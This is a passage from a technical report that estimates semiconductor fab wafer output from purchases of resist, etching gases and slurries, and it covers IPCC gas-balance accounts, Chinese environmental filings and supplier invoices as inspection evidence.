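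The mass of abrasive particles is a better measure of slurry purchases than litres, because adding water does not change it, but it does not account for reuse. A fab that recovers and reuses half its spent slurry needs to buy only about half as much. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) encouraged recycling of chemicals and water in polishing, so an inspector would have to check the fab's plumbing for recycling lines as well as its purchase records.

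One polishing step may use more than one slurry. A fab may remove most of a copper layer with one slurry and finish the surface with another. The two have different flow rates and polishing times, so each slurry needs a separate estimate.

### Coats and polishing steps by node

Counts of resist coats and polishing steps are hard to find, even for processes that fabs have run for years. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Surfactants Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), written by chipmakers and their suppliers, reports that current devices have 70 or more lithography layers. *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (Patel, 2021) also gives more than 70 lithography passes for a leading-edge wafer, and forecasts more than 20 EUV exposures for TSMC's 3 nm process. Each exposure needs a fresh coat of resist, so these figures are minimum counts of coats.

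In *Beyond the Resist*, the chip-analysis firm TechInsights models advanced nodes as using 1.5 to 2.2 times as much fluorinated lithography material as the 28 nm node. If material use is proportional to the number of coats, and an advanced wafer has 70 coats, a 28 nm wafer has between 32 and 47.

A similar calculation suggests that a 7 nm wafer made without EUV has about 90 coats. MacGillivray (2024), in *PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, also from TechInsights, reports a modelled fall of 21.9 per cent in chemicals containing PFAS (fluorinated compounds) after the move from deep-ultraviolet to EUV lithography. The model covers resist, antireflective coatings, topcoats and some other liquids that fabs spin onto the wafer. The estimate assumes that a 7 nm wafer made with EUV has 70 coats and that the fall reflects fewer coats. It is rough, because the amount of fluorine in each coat has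 also changed, and MacGillivray's comparison may include differences between nodes.

The number of polishing steps depends heavily on the number of wiring levels, since a fab normally polishes each copper level once. Krishnan and colleagues modelled six levels. Adding one polish for the trenches that isolate transistors and one for the metal contacts gives eight steps. *Environmental Challenges for 45-nm and 32-nm node CMOS Logic* assumes ten levels and a metal gate, which brings the total to 13 if the gate needs its own polish. A 28 nm process probably needs a similar number.

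| Process | Layers | Resist coats | Polishing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm logic | 6 wiring levels (modelled) | No count found | 8 (estimated) |
| 28 nm logic | 10 wiring levels (estimated) | 32–47 (estimated) | 13 (estimated) |
| 7 nm logic without EUV | No count found | About 90 (estimated) | More than 28 nm (modelled) |
| 7 nm logic with EUV | No count found | About 70 (estimated) | More than 28 nm (modelled) |
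| 3 nm logic | No count found | Over 70, including over 20 for EUV (estimated) | More than 7 nm (modelled) |
| DRAM | No count found | No count found | No count found |
| 3D NAND | 48–128 memory layers (modelled) | No count found | No count found |

No entry is a measurement from a production fab. The statements that polishing steps increase come from imec's December 2020 analysis of nodes from 28 nm to 2 nm.

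Rolin lists process models for three generations of DRAM and for 3D NAND, the flash memory used in storage drives, but does not say how many coats of resist they need. DRAM has fewer wiring levels than advanced logic, so it probably needs fewer polishing steps. The advertised number of layers in 3D NAND is the number of memory cells stacked on top of each other. The fab deposits a tall stack of films and etches holes through many of them at once, so a 128-layer chip does not need 128 coats of resist. Adding layers raises gas use much more than resist use. An inspector who treated those layers like the patterned layers of a logic chip would expect far too much resist per wafer and estimate too few wafers.

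### Why use per wafer rises and falls

Between the 28 nm and 7 nm nodes, features became too fine to print with one deep-ultraviolet exposure. In imec's models, as Rolin lists them, the distance from one metal line to the next shrinks from 90 to 40 nanometres. Fabs responded with multiple patterning, which has two main forms.

The simpler form splits the pattern between two or more masks. The fab coats, exposes and etches the wafer for each mask in turn, so every extra mask adds a coat of resist and an etch. In the other form, the fab prints widely spaced temporary lines and deposits a film over them. It etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, then removes the lines, leaving twice as many lines of film. Repeating these steps gives four times as many. Each doubling adds deposition and etching but no new coat of resist, although the fab still needs further exposures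 to cut the lines to length. Gas use can therefore grow much faster than resist use.

TechInsights' figures fit that explanation. Advanced wafers use 5 to 7 times as much fluorinated etching gas as 28 nm wafers, but only 1.5 to 2.2 times as much fluorinated lithography material. An analyst who applied 28 nm factors to a fab making advanced wafers would overestimate its output by a factor of 5 to 7 from the etching gas and about 2 from the lithography materials. The disagreement between the two estimates would suggest that the analyst had the wrong node. The difference in ratios also means that the two-equation method could separate 28 nm wafers from advanced ones fairly well.

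EUV light prints finer lines in one exposure, which according to Rolin removes some of these repeated deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, as well as immersion exposures, and slows the growth in total complexity. The reduction does not last, and imec expected lines less than 30 nanometres apart to need several EUV exposures. Its 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm models all have spacings below that. MacGillivray describes PFAS use falling at the switch to EUV, rising as mask counts grow, and probably falling again with the next generation of EUV machines, which should need about 10 to 15 per cent fewer masks.

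A node's name does not show which patterning method a fab used. imec notes that not every manufacturer adopted EUV at 7 nm, because several methods can produce the same line spacing. On the estimates in the table, an inspector who assumed 70 coats at a fab that used 90 would overstate its output by 29 per cent. The correct choice is obvious for a fab without EUV machines, but if a fab has a few, the inspector needs to know which layers they print.

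The models also give different figures for the increase, though they measure different things. imec calculated that greenhouse gas emissions per wafer grow 2.5 times between 28 nm and 2 nm, far less than the 5 to 7 times that TechInsights gives for etching gas. imec includes chamber cleaning, weights each gas by its effect on the climate and assumes that equipment destroys 95 per cent of the NF₃. TechInsights describes its figure as an index of the intensity of fluorinated etching gas. Neither figure measures kilograms purchased, and an inspector could not safely substitute one for the other.

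### Changes that would break a calibration

Slightly adjusting a dose or a cleaning step changes how much material a fab uses per wafer, and a new technology can eliminate a whole category of purchases.

A switch to dry resist would make estimates based on liquid resist too low. Patel describes a process from the toolmaker Lam Research that deposits a metal-containing resist from vapour, so no liquid spins off the wafer. Suppose a wafer takes 70 coats of 0.5 millilitres each, or 35 millilitres in all, and the fab switches its 20 EUV coats to the dry process. Each wafer then uses 25 millilitres of liquid resist, and an inspector who still assumes 35 would miss two wafers in seven. If the inspector tracked only liquid EUV resist, the fab would appear to have stopped making advanced wafers.

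Metal-oxide resist, also a new material for EUV, causes less trouble because the fab still spins it on as a liquid, using existing coating machines with an upgrade. Inspectors would need to recalibrate their figure for the volume per coat, which might change. They would also have to add metal-oxide resist to their list of EUV resists if the list included only the older, chemically amplified products.

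In chamber cleaning, a fab can replace NF₃ with fluorine. Semiconductor Digest describes tests of a mixture of argon, nitrogen and fluorine that removed silicon completely and evenly without adding significant contamination. Some fabs could also make fluorine on site, and it would then not appear on invoices as a cleaning gas. An inspector would have to look for purchases of the hydrogen fluoride fed to the generator. Adding up the fluorine in these purchases would help, because a kilogram of NF₃ contains 0.8 kilograms of fluorine, although the two gases may clean with different efficiency.

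Manufacturers are also introducing new metals to lower the electrical resistance of the densest wiring, according to imec. Molybdenum is one replacement for tungsten in both logic and 3D NAND. Replacing a tungsten layer removes a deposition step that used WF₆. Molybdenum typically comes from a solid compound, so the replacement might not appear in the gas records. A sharp fall in WF₆ purchases could therefore mean that a fab is making fewer wafers or that it has switched metals, and purchases of molybdenum compounds would help distinguish the two.

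Other changes reduce the number of passes. Tech Design Forums' *Sustainability work puts numbers on chipmaking production at IEDM* describes Sculpta, an Applied Materials product that eliminates some of the double patterning used with EUV. Applied estimates that it saves about 15 kilowatt-hours per wafer. Eliminating those exposures would also save resist and gas. Fluorine-free resists, which Fujifilm has begun sending to customers for testing, would lower any estimate based on PFAS, even if the number of coats and litres stayed the same. The effect would be limited, because TechInsights calculates that these resists could replace less than 20 per cent of the lithography materials at advanced nodes.

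Most of these changes take time and leave records. According to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, replacing a single lithography material takes months to years. Engineers test the replacement on each affected layer, managers approve a qualification plan, and some customers then repeat the checks. An inspector could use those records to date each break in the calibration, including any forced by a shortage. Reducing the dispense volume may leave fewer records, but Feng and colleagues describe a server that can send one coating recipe to many machines. If the fab kept old versions of the recipe, they would show when the dose changed.

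### Which materials point to advanced wafers

Old and new processes both use NF₃, silane, fluorocarbons and copper slurries, so the totals for a fab that runs both are little help in estimating how many advanced wafers it made. EUV resist is much more specific, because a fab has no production use for it without an EUV machine. Memory makers also use EUV for DRAM, however, so EUV resist is not necessarily for AI chips, or even for logic.

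At 20 coats of half a millilitre each, a 3 nm wafer takes 10 millilitres of EUV resist. The hidden run of 71,000 wafers from the earlier example would need only about 710 litres, before allowing for test wafers and waste, and a fab could store that in one room. EUV resist is good evidence of the type of production, but because so little is used, an inspector who relied on it would have to account for nearly all of it.

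Immersion resist is a weaker marker of the node, because imec's models include the machines that use it at 28 nm as well as at the most advanced nodes. These are deep-ultraviolet machines with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Immersion resist can help to exclude much older processes, but to separate 28 nm from 7 nm, an inspector would need to know which immersion products the fab uses on which layers.

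The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium reports that a 300 mm fab making chips from 120 nm down to 7 nm or below can have more than 100 qualified lithography products, at least half of them deep-ultraviolet resists. A fab may use one product on a single layer or on several tens of layers. If an inspector finds a resist that the fab uses on exactly one layer, each product wafer takes one dose of it, so the estimate no longer depends on the total number of coats or on the 10 per cent error that limited every estimate in the worked example.

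Suppose the inspector finds ten such resists and keeps the other assumptions: 15 per cent for the dose and 5 per cent for stock records, both independent between products, and a shared 5 per cent for non-product wafers. The combined error is

√((15² + 5²) / 10 + 5²) ≈ 7 per cent

compared with 11 per cent for ten materials before. The true gain may be smaller, because engineers who reduce one dose are likely to reduce several. The method also requires the fab's layer-by-layer recipes, which an outside analyst would not have.

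Slurries can be used similarly. ITRS reports that fabs polish the trenches that isolate transistors, the metal contacts, the gate and the wiring, using slurries that contain particles of silica, alumina or ceria. Old and new processes both polish the isolation trenches once per wafer, so purchases of a slurry reserved for that step could give the total number of wafers at a fab that runs both. Purchases of a slurry for metal gates would leave out wafers made with the oldest processes. The particle type alone does not identify the step, because the same abrasive can serve several.

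Hydrogen purchases may be an unreliable second marker of EUV output, because a fab that recycles the hydrogen its EUV machines need could increase output without buying proportionally more. Design & Reuse reports a trial that recovered hydrogen from an EUV light source, purified it and reused more than 10 million standard litres.

### How much of this comes from real fabs

imec's virtual fab has the broadest coverage of any source discussed here. It started from data from imec's own 300 mm fab and from equipment suppliers. Rolin adds industry partners, public databases, scientific literature and questionnaires to the supply chain. Its inventory covers about 70 speciality gases and 50 chemicals. These are real recipes and tools, but imec runs a research fab, and a model has to convert its data into the behaviour of a factory working at full volume.

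The resulting nodes are composites. Rolin calls them "generic but representative of foundry nodes", and imec states in the tool's disclaimer that they do not represent any specific manufacturer. Gallagher (2025), in *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing*, charts the model's total material use and mask layers for seven processes, including 7 nm with and without EUV, and describes the output as "proxy data". As of Rolin's 2022 account, the model did not track waste streams and could not be checked by comparing everything that entered a fab with everything that left.

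Agreement between published studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many use the same model. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the manufacturing emissions of Google's AI chips using Google's own figures for die size and yield, but takes its wafer-processing inventory from imec. *CarbonClarity* (2025) notes that ACT, another carbon model, also takes its gas figures from imec reports. A Design & Reuse article on imec's work acknowledges that official validation will require companies to share more data.

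Older inventories are also related to one another. The 45 nm and 32 nm study updated the 130 nm inventory with new materials and more wiring. Boyd, who had worked on the 130 nm study, later wrote a doctoral thesis covering seven generations of logic as well as flash memory and DRAM. In 2020 imec wrote that the latest published mass balances for chip manufacturing still dated from the 32 nm node, which was mainstream around 2010.

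TechInsights' model is commercial, and MacGillivray describes its results as representative of fabs producing each node without giving the underlying measurements. The model's ratios between nodes are useful for spotting an implausible declaration, but an inspector would have trouble defending an accusation that depended on them.

Academic scaling formulas are riskier still. *ForgetMeNot* scales chemical use with chip area and the number of etching steps, and reports matching measured fab emissions to within 5 per cent. One of its coefficients is 0.005 grams per square millimetre per etch, or about 350 grams per etch for a 300 mm wafer. That is roughly 900 times the illustrative 0.4-gram etch above. With about 20 etches at 14 nm, each wafer would take 7 kilograms.

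A comparison with figures from Krishnan and colleagues suggests that the 7 kilograms cannot be literal gas consumption. If it were all carbon tetrafluoride and 30 per cent broke down, the rest would have the warming effect of about 36 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For a 130 nm wafer, Krishnan and colleagues put all the greenhouse gases leaving the process chambers, before treatment, at the equivalent of about 0.22 tonnes. A newer node would emit more, but hardly 160 times more. The model may match emissions well because it was calibrated to each fab's reports, which would let other terms compensate for a coefficient that is far too large. Dividing gas purchases by this coefficient would greatly underestimate wafer output.

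None of these sources comes close to the 3.6 per cent error needed to detect the hidden run reliably. Some fabs may already have better data. Tech Design Forums describes EcoTwin, an Applied Materials product that monitors the chemical and energy use of fab equipment in real time. An inspector could match EcoTwin's records to the log of wafers passing through each tool to get the fab's actual use per wafer pass.

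## Gas accounts and environmental filings kept by factories

Fabs already draw up a mass balance for some of their gases, because many etching and cleaning gases are potent greenhouse gases and governments need to estimate how much escapes. *Electronics Industry Emissions* (Beu, Raoux and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method. It is part of the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for countries compiling national emissions inventories. As of June 2024, the US Code of Federal Regulations required nearly the same calculation. Chip plants had to report if their emissions at full capacity would reach the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

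### The yearly balance and the gas left in cylinders

The IPCC method calculates a fab's yearly consumption of a gas, C, with the mass balance described earlier, except that it uses a single term, T, for all gas transferred out. T is the sum of the gas resold and the gas left in cylinders returned to the supplier (the heels).

A fab does not have to weigh every returned cylinder. For each type of container, it can multiply the number returned (N) by their full capacity (F) and by the fraction of gas left inside (h):

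T = h₁N₁F₁ + h₂N₂F₂ + …

The IPCC default for h is 0.1, or 10 per cent. Suppose a fab starts the year with 20 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), buys 100, ends with 15 and returns containers that would hold 105 tonnes when full. With the default heel, it returned 10.5 tonnes of gas and consumed 94.5. If the true heel was 5 per cent, it consumed 99.75 tonnes, and an inspector using the default would underestimate wafer output by about 5 per cent. That error alone exceeds the 3.6 per cent needed to detect the hidden run reliably. It would also recur every year, like the constant biases at the Japanese plutonium plants.

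The fab can remove most of this error by measuring its own heels. Beu and colleagues suggest using the weights in suppliers' documents or converting the cylinder's measured pressure to mass. The pressure method works for NF₃ but not for a gas stored as a liquid, because the pressure hardly falls until the liquid has gone. US regulations call for a heel factor specific to each gas and fab, with a separate term for containers that the fab weighs in exceptional circumstances.

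Both methods count a cylinder in use at the end of the year as full, so gas already drawn from it appears in the next year's consumption. At a fab that always has the same number of cylinders connected, this makes little difference to the annual figure, but it could distort a monthly one.

The accounts cover fluorinated gases and nitrous oxide, but not silane, tungsten hexafluoride, photoresist or slurry. The IPCC guidelines also call for fabs to track fluorine because it can form greenhouse gases during use, though it is not one itself. An account that follows the guidelines would therefore show a switch from NF₃ to fluorine for chamber cleaning.

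### Splitting the gas between processes

The share of a gas that escapes unreacted depends on the process, so a fab also has to work out how much it used for each kind of step. Both methods multiply total consumption by a fraction for each process:

Cₚ = Φₚ × C

Beu and colleagues prefer that fabs measure these amounts with flow controllers or scales. Where that isn't feasible, a fab can calculate the fractions with an engineering model based on a count, such as wafer passes or wafer starts.

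Suppose the fab above runs 4 million deposition passes, each needing 20 grams of NF₃ for chamber cleaning, and 1 million etching passes that use 5 grams each. Its model predicts 80 tonnes for cleaning and 5 for etching, so cleaning accounts for 94 per cent of the predicted total. The fab consumed 94.5 tonnes according to the balance, and it assigns 94 per cent of that to cleaning.

To build this model, the fab's engineers multiply the known number of passes by the gas used per pass to predict total gas use. An inspector would know the gas use and need to estimate the number of passes from it.

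### The accuracy test, run backwards

The IPCC guidelines include a test of such models. The fab selects the gas it uses most among the fluorinated gases that serve several kinds of process. It then compares modelled and actual consumption of that gas over at least 30 days, while production is at least 70 per cent of the year's average rate. If the difference exceeds 20 per cent of actual consumption, the engineers must revise the model until the difference is within that limit.

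A model that just passes can therefore predict anything from 80 to 120 per cent of the gas actually used. If such a model were used to estimate wafer output from gas use, its estimate for the imaginary fab that makes 600,000 wafers a year could be anywhere between 500,000 and 750,000.

A fab could also meet the test while hiding wafers. If it left a fifth of its wafer passes out of the model and used correct figures for the rest, the model would predict 80 per cent of the gas, which is just close enough to meet the test. It could hide more by raising the model's figure for gas used per pass, and the instruction to revise a failing model gives it an opportunity to do so. The test is meant to make emissions estimates reasonable, not to detect hidden wafers.

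A model can also pass the check with wrong figures for individual processes, because too much gas for cleaning and too little for etching can still add up to the right total. If the fab then shifts towards products that need more etching, the errors may no longer cancel. The guidelines also let fabs exclude research and the commissioning of new tools from the model, although the gas for both stays in the purchase totals. An inspector who divided all purchases by the model's gas use per wafer would count that gas as extra output.

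But 20 per cent is only the threshold for an acceptable model, and a good one may do much better. Beu and colleagues note that fabs tightly control gas flow, pressure and temperature when they run a given recipe. The fraction of gas that escapes then typically varies by less than 5 per cent from wafer to wafer. This figure is for emissions, but it suggests that much of the modelling error comes from averaging over the hundreds or thousands of recipes in a fab.

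The test shows that fabs can be expected to keep a model linking wafer passes to gas use and a gas balance to compare it with. An inspector could fix the model in advance, count the wafers independently and ask for the comparison every month instead of once. The spread of the monthly differences would then show how accurately gas use predicts output at that fab.

Beu and colleagues expect manufacturers generally to have good records of gas consumption, but they still treat consumption and heels as uncertain inputs to the balance. They recommend Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The simpler method of adding squared errors is unsuitable for many of their emission factors because, in theory, it requires relative standard errors below 30 per cent.

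### Why wafer area is a poor guide to gas

The simplest IPCC method multiplies the area of all the wafers a plant processes, including test wafers, by a default emission per square metre for each gas, so it does not use gas records. It does not account for which gases the plant uses, what it uses them for, or whether it destroys them in the exhaust. Beu and colleagues call it the least accurate method and reserve it for when no plant data are available. They could not quantify its uncertainty, but they note that gas consumption varies widely between memory and logic chips.

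Some of those faults matter only for emissions, since what happens in the exhaust does not affect an inspector's count of purchases. Differences between products do matter, because reversing the method means dividing a particular fab's gas by an industry average.

When the area processed is unknown, the guidelines suggest taking a fab's capacity from a commercial database and assuming 80 per cent utilisation. Average utilisation worldwide ranged from 76 to 91 per cent between 1991 and 2000. Assuming 80 per cent in a year when the average was 91 per cent would have underestimated output by 12 per cent. For worldwide output, this crude estimate could be closer than a gas model that only just passes the test. An individual fab's utilisation can be much further from the average, and the method misses any fab that is not in the database.

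### What outsiders can see

Outsiders are more likely to see data on emissions than on purchases. Beu and colleagues say that companies often treat capacity, utilisation and the area of wafers processed as confidential. They suggest that a country with at least three manufacturers can protect information about gas use by publishing national totals. An analyst could not work out from such a total how much gas any one fab had bought.

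Working back from emissions to purchases adds large errors. In the IPCC method, emissions of an unreacted gas are

emissions = C × (1 − U) × (1 − D)

where U is the fraction that the process breaks down and D the fraction that exhaust treatment removes. Suppose the treatment destroys 95 per cent of the gas whenever it is running. If it never stops, 5 per cent of the unreacted gas escapes. If it is out of service for 5 per cent of the time, 9.75 per cent escapes. Emissions almost double, although the fab has bought the same gas and made the same wafers.

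The fraction of each gas that breaks down is also hard to know from outside the factory. For 300 mm wafers, Beu and colleagues give the default unreacted share of carbon tetrafluoride an uncertainty of 60 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The corresponding uncertainty for NF₃ broken apart before it enters the cleaning chamber is 400 per cent. Estimates based on atmospheric measurements of these gases would have the same problem.

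Exhaust measurements are more useful to an inspector inside the fab. In one of the IPCC's more accurate methods, engineers measure the gases in the exhaust stacks and relate them to the amount the connected tools consumed during the same period. Comparing the result with an estimate based on purchases can reveal a bias in either, which provides a partial physical check on the fab's gas accounts.

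US plants in the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program must report how much fluorinated gas and nitrous oxide they consume and emit. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending these reports for most industries, including electronics. The accounts for earlier years would still exist, and an inspector would need them to reconstruct past production.

### A Chinese materials list with its figures intact

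Chinese environmental filings cover more materials than the greenhouse gas accounts. A company submits an impact report before it builds a plant and an acceptance report once the plant is running. Both have a table of materials.

Runxi Microelectronics, part of the China Resources group, makes power chips on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers in Chongqing. The acceptance report, 润西微电子's *华润微电子12吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2023), gives a design capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, actual output of 25,000 during the inspection and about 25 lithography passes per wafer. Its materials table has columns for planned and actual yearly use, but all 112 rows are blank. Dividing actual use by output would have given the use per wafer at a working plant.

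The planned figures are still available in the earlier impact report, 润西微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021), which also lists 112 materials. The table below shows the planned quantities of some of these materials divided by the planned output of 360,000 wafers a year. These per-wafer figures include whatever Runxi expected to use on test wafers.

| Material | Planned use (tonnes a year) | Use per wafer (grams) |
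|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 8.02 | 22 |
| Hexafluoroethane | 11.76 | 33 |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 2.41 | 6.7 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 2.10 | 5.8 |
| Silane | 6.65 | 18 |
| Nitrous oxide | 18.34 | 51 |
| Developer (25% solution) | 74.37 | 207 |
| Ceria slurry for isolation trenches | 8.07 | 22 |
| All four slurries | 91.89 | 255 |

The first row of Runxi's list casts doubt on all these figures. It gives 33,000 silicon wafers under the heading "annual use", but the plant was to make 30,000 a month. The number looks like one month's supply with a tenth added for tests and breakages. If the other rows are also monthly, every per-wafer figure in the table should be 12 times higher.

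The figures are probably yearly, judging by the chemistry. Fabs normally dilute this developer to about 2.4 per cent. If the figures are yearly, the 207 grams of concentrate used per wafer makes roughly 87 millilitres of diluted developer for each of 25 passes, enough to cover a 300 mm wafer to a depth of 1.2 millimetres. Monthly figures would mean twelve times as much developer, a layer 15 millimetres deep, which is far more than could stay on the wafer. The tungsten use also fits yearly figures better. If a fifth of the tungsten hexafluoride becomes film, as in the earlier example, yearly figures give about half a micrometre of tungsten per wafer, while monthly figures give more than 6 micrometres, which is implausibly thick.

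It's less certain that Runxi based the list on full output. The planned equipment includes only three lithography exposure machines. To give 360,000 wafers a year 25 exposures each, every machine would have to expose about 350 wafers an hour around the clock, and few are that fast. At 200 wafers an hour each, the three machines could handle about 207,000 wafers a year. If Runxi based its list of materials on that output, the true use per wafer would be 1.7 times the figures in the table. By the time of the acceptance report, the company had added 66 tools to the 264 it planned.

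Resist is the material an inspector would most like to find in the list, but its entries are the hardest to interpret. One row, whose name means "resist liquid rinse", lists 120.5 tonnes, or 13 grams per pass. That is far too much for a coat of resist, so the row is probably solvent. Another row, whose name combines "photoresist" with the abbreviation of a chemical that helps resist stick to the wafer, lists 1.8 tonnes, or 0.2 grams per pass. That is about half the smallest dose that worked in TSMC's trials, so neither row gives a credible figure for resist per wafer.

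The slurry data are clearer. "STI" in the ceria slurry's name usually stands for shallow trench isolation, so this may be one of the slurries used in only a single step, whose consumption can be converted directly into a wafer count. At 22 grams per wafer, Runxi must have planned to dilute it heavily.

In the acceptance report, Runxi explains that the planned quantities were estimates from the feasibility stage and that actual use differed. The company had also postponed the copper and some other metal steps and installed only 8 of the 12 planned machines for growing silicon layers. The list therefore includes materials for steps the plant was not running.

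Site-wide purchases would not be enough, because the plant shares its chemical stores with an older line that can make 60,000 8-inch wafers a month. An inspector would need records of which line received each delivery. The US regulations deal with this problem for gases by requiring the company to divide a shared supply among the fabs that use it.

### Testing a factor at other plants

The obvious test is to apply Runxi's use per wafer to another plant with a known output. Yandong Microelectronics planned a 12-inch line in Beijing for 40,000 wafers a month. Its impact report, 燕东微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021), omits the tables of equipment and materials as trade secrets, so gas and slurry use can't be compared. The report includes wastewater figures, but these are only a rough substitute because much of the water rinses wafers and cools machines.

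Runxi planned to discharge 4,654 cubic metres of production wastewater a day while making 1,000 wafers a day, or 4.65 cubic metres per wafer. Yandong planned to discharge 3,084 cubic metres a day, or 2.31 per wafer. Applying Runxi's factor to Yandong's wastewater would give an estimate of about 19,900 wafers a month, roughly half of Yandong's planned output. Part of the difference may come from recycling, since Yandong planned to reuse 95 per cent of its industrial water.

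The factor doesn't hold even at Runxi's own plant. During the acceptance inspection, output was 17 per cent below design, but wastewater was only 2.5 per cent lower, at 4,537 cubic metres a day, or 5.4 cubic metres per wafer. Using the planned factor, an inspector would have estimated 29,200 wafers a month when the plant was making 25,000. The two wastewater figures may not cover exactly the same streams, but one would expect this gap if much of the water flows whether or not the line is full. Any gas or slurry that keeps flowing while a tool waits for wafers would cause the same kind of error.

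A test with gases would need a second plant with an intact materials list and a similar product. Even a successful test would provide little information about AI chips, because Runxi makes 90 nm power devices with about 25 lithography passes, while advanced logic takes 70 or more.

### What the blanked filings still reveal

CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM, removed much more from the acceptance report for the first phase of a Beijing plant, 长鑫集电's *集成电路标准厂房（二期）项目（一阶段）竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2024). The report leaves output, equipment and materials blank but gives the phase's planned wastewater as 5.64 million tonnes a year. Dividing this by the planned wastewater per wafer at Yandong or Runxi gives 204,000 or 101,000 wafers a month, respectively. Neither of those plants makes DRAM, so the true number could lie outside that range.

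A national standard that limits wastewater per unit of product might provide a firmer bound on planned output. CXMT states that its plans are within the limit, so dividing its planned wastewater by the limit would give the smallest planned output consistent with that statement.

The filings also give pollution figures, but these depend on how well a plant treats its waste and how cautious its planners were, as well as on output. At CXMT's plant, organic pollution in wastewater was 65 per cent of the planned amount but ammonia was only 21 per cent. Its air pollutants ranged from 24 per cent for volatile organic compounds to 70 per cent for sulphur dioxide, so the figures can't all equal the plant's utilisation. At Runxi, yearly discharges of ammonia and organic pollution in wastewater were both 86 per cent of the permitted amounts while the line was running at 83 per cent of capacity, but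 this agreement may be a coincidence.

Output can also exceed approved capacity. China's list of major changes to a project includes increases in production capacity of 30 per cent or more, so a plant approved for 30,000 wafers a month could grow to almost 39,000 before reaching that threshold, although emissions limits might stop it sooner.

An inspector with the right to see unredacted acceptance reports would be in a much better position, because each report would give a plant's planned use, actual use and output during the inspection. The inspector could then test a factor from one plant on the next. The output figure would still come from the company, so someone would have to count wafers independently at one or more plants. Unredacted copies may not be hard to find, because the same Beijing design institute compiled both of Runxi's reports and CXMT's.

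## What supplier invoices and sales records could show

A fab's gas accounts and environmental filings come from the company under inspection, but its suppliers keep their own records of what they delivered. A fab that wanted to understate its purchases would need its suppliers to falsify their records too.

### What a delivery record contains

The invoice and delivery note for each shipment of resist, gas or slurry normally give the product code, quantity, container, destination, date and price. A certificate of analysis adds the lot number and the supplier's test results. These documents don't normally show when the fab used the material, or for which layer or chip.

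The missing layer matters more for some products than for others. Suppose a supplier delivers 24 one-gallon bottles of a resist, or 91 litres, and the fab dispenses half a millilitre per coat. That is enough for about 182,000 coats. The delivery covers up to 182,000 wafers if the fab uses the resist on one layer, but only about 18,000 if it uses it on ten.

Fabs generally log which lot of photoresist they load onto which machine, so that they can trace a bad batch to the wafers it touched. An inspector with access to those logs could use the lot number to follow a bottle from the supplier's warehouse to a coating machine, and find which layer it was used for and when. Without the logs, the expiry date still gives a rough limit on when the fab could have used the resist.

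An analyst also has to choose between order dates and delivery dates. According to 东方财富网's *日本JSR光刻胶交货周期据悉从约三个月延长至四个月* (2026), which cites the research firm TrendForce, the Japanese resist maker JSR now takes about four months to deliver instead of three. A fab with steady needs would respond by ordering a month earlier, placing 13 months' worth of orders in 12 months. Counting orders would then overstate that year's production by about 8 per cent. Delivery dates avoid this error, unless the fab is also building up a stockpile.

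### Why product codes are informative

According to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, replacing a lithography material takes a fab months to years of testing. Fabs therefore tend to buy the same products from the same suppliers for a long time. If one of those products disappears from the invoices while the fab keeps running, the inspector has good reason to ask why.

The codes can be very specific. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, the world's largest resist maker, describes its resists in its *Integrated Report 2024* (2025) as custom-made for each customer's application and manufacturing process. A line in its ledger might therefore identify one process at one customer. The engineers who adapted the resist probably know which layer it was for, even though the invoice doesn't show it.

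Companies further up the supply chain that make photoresist ingredients may hold a third set of records. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a study for Mizuho Bank, explains that one newer kind of EUV resist requires a dedicated reaction vessel for each of its main ingredients, because any contamination would ruin the product. If an ingredient goes into only one resist, its maker's batch records would show the maximum amount of that resist that anyone could have sold.

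Long-term purchase agreements would also show how much material a fab expected to need. *Semiconductor makers inspire chemical investments* (Bettenhausen, 2022) reports that chipmakers were offering suppliers such agreements in return for new capacity, including for fabs they had not fully committed to building. It also quotes the head of the materials company Entegris as finding chipmakers more willing than before to qualify new suppliers. That makes supply more secure, but an inspector would have to collect records from more companies.

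### Who sells the materials

Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, held about 90 per cent of the EUV resist market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm QYResearch reported by Digital Today. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *統合レポート 2026* (2026) gives the company's own 2025 market share for each type of resist, based on the Fuji Chimera Research Institute's estimates of shipment volume.

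| Type of resist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's share, 2024 (projected) | Share, 2025 | World rank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 28.0% | 29.3% | 1 |
| ArF (includes immersion) | 15.9% | 14.4% | 4 |
| KrF | 32.4% | 33.3% | 1 |
| g-line and i-line | 22.7% | 25.3% | 1 |
| All types | 24.7% | 26.1% | 1 |

ArF and KrF resists are for two kinds of deep-ultraviolet light, and g-line and i-line resists are for older machines. Immersion resist is a kind of ArF resist, and the company does not give a separate share for it. The company ranks fourth in ArF resist with a 14.4 per cent share, so three other suppliers sell more. An inspector would need sales records from more suppliers for immersion resist than for EUV resist.

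Public market-share figures for the other materials are much poorer. The public summary of *Global Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Market Analysis and Forecast 2026-2032* lists eight main producers of NF₃, including SK Materials and Hyosung of South Korea, Kanto Denka Kogyo of Japan and PERIC of China, but leaves the combined share of the top three blank. Comparable public figures are also lacking for tungsten hexafluoride and slurry. Entegris became a major slurry supplier when it bought CMC Materials for $6.5 billion.

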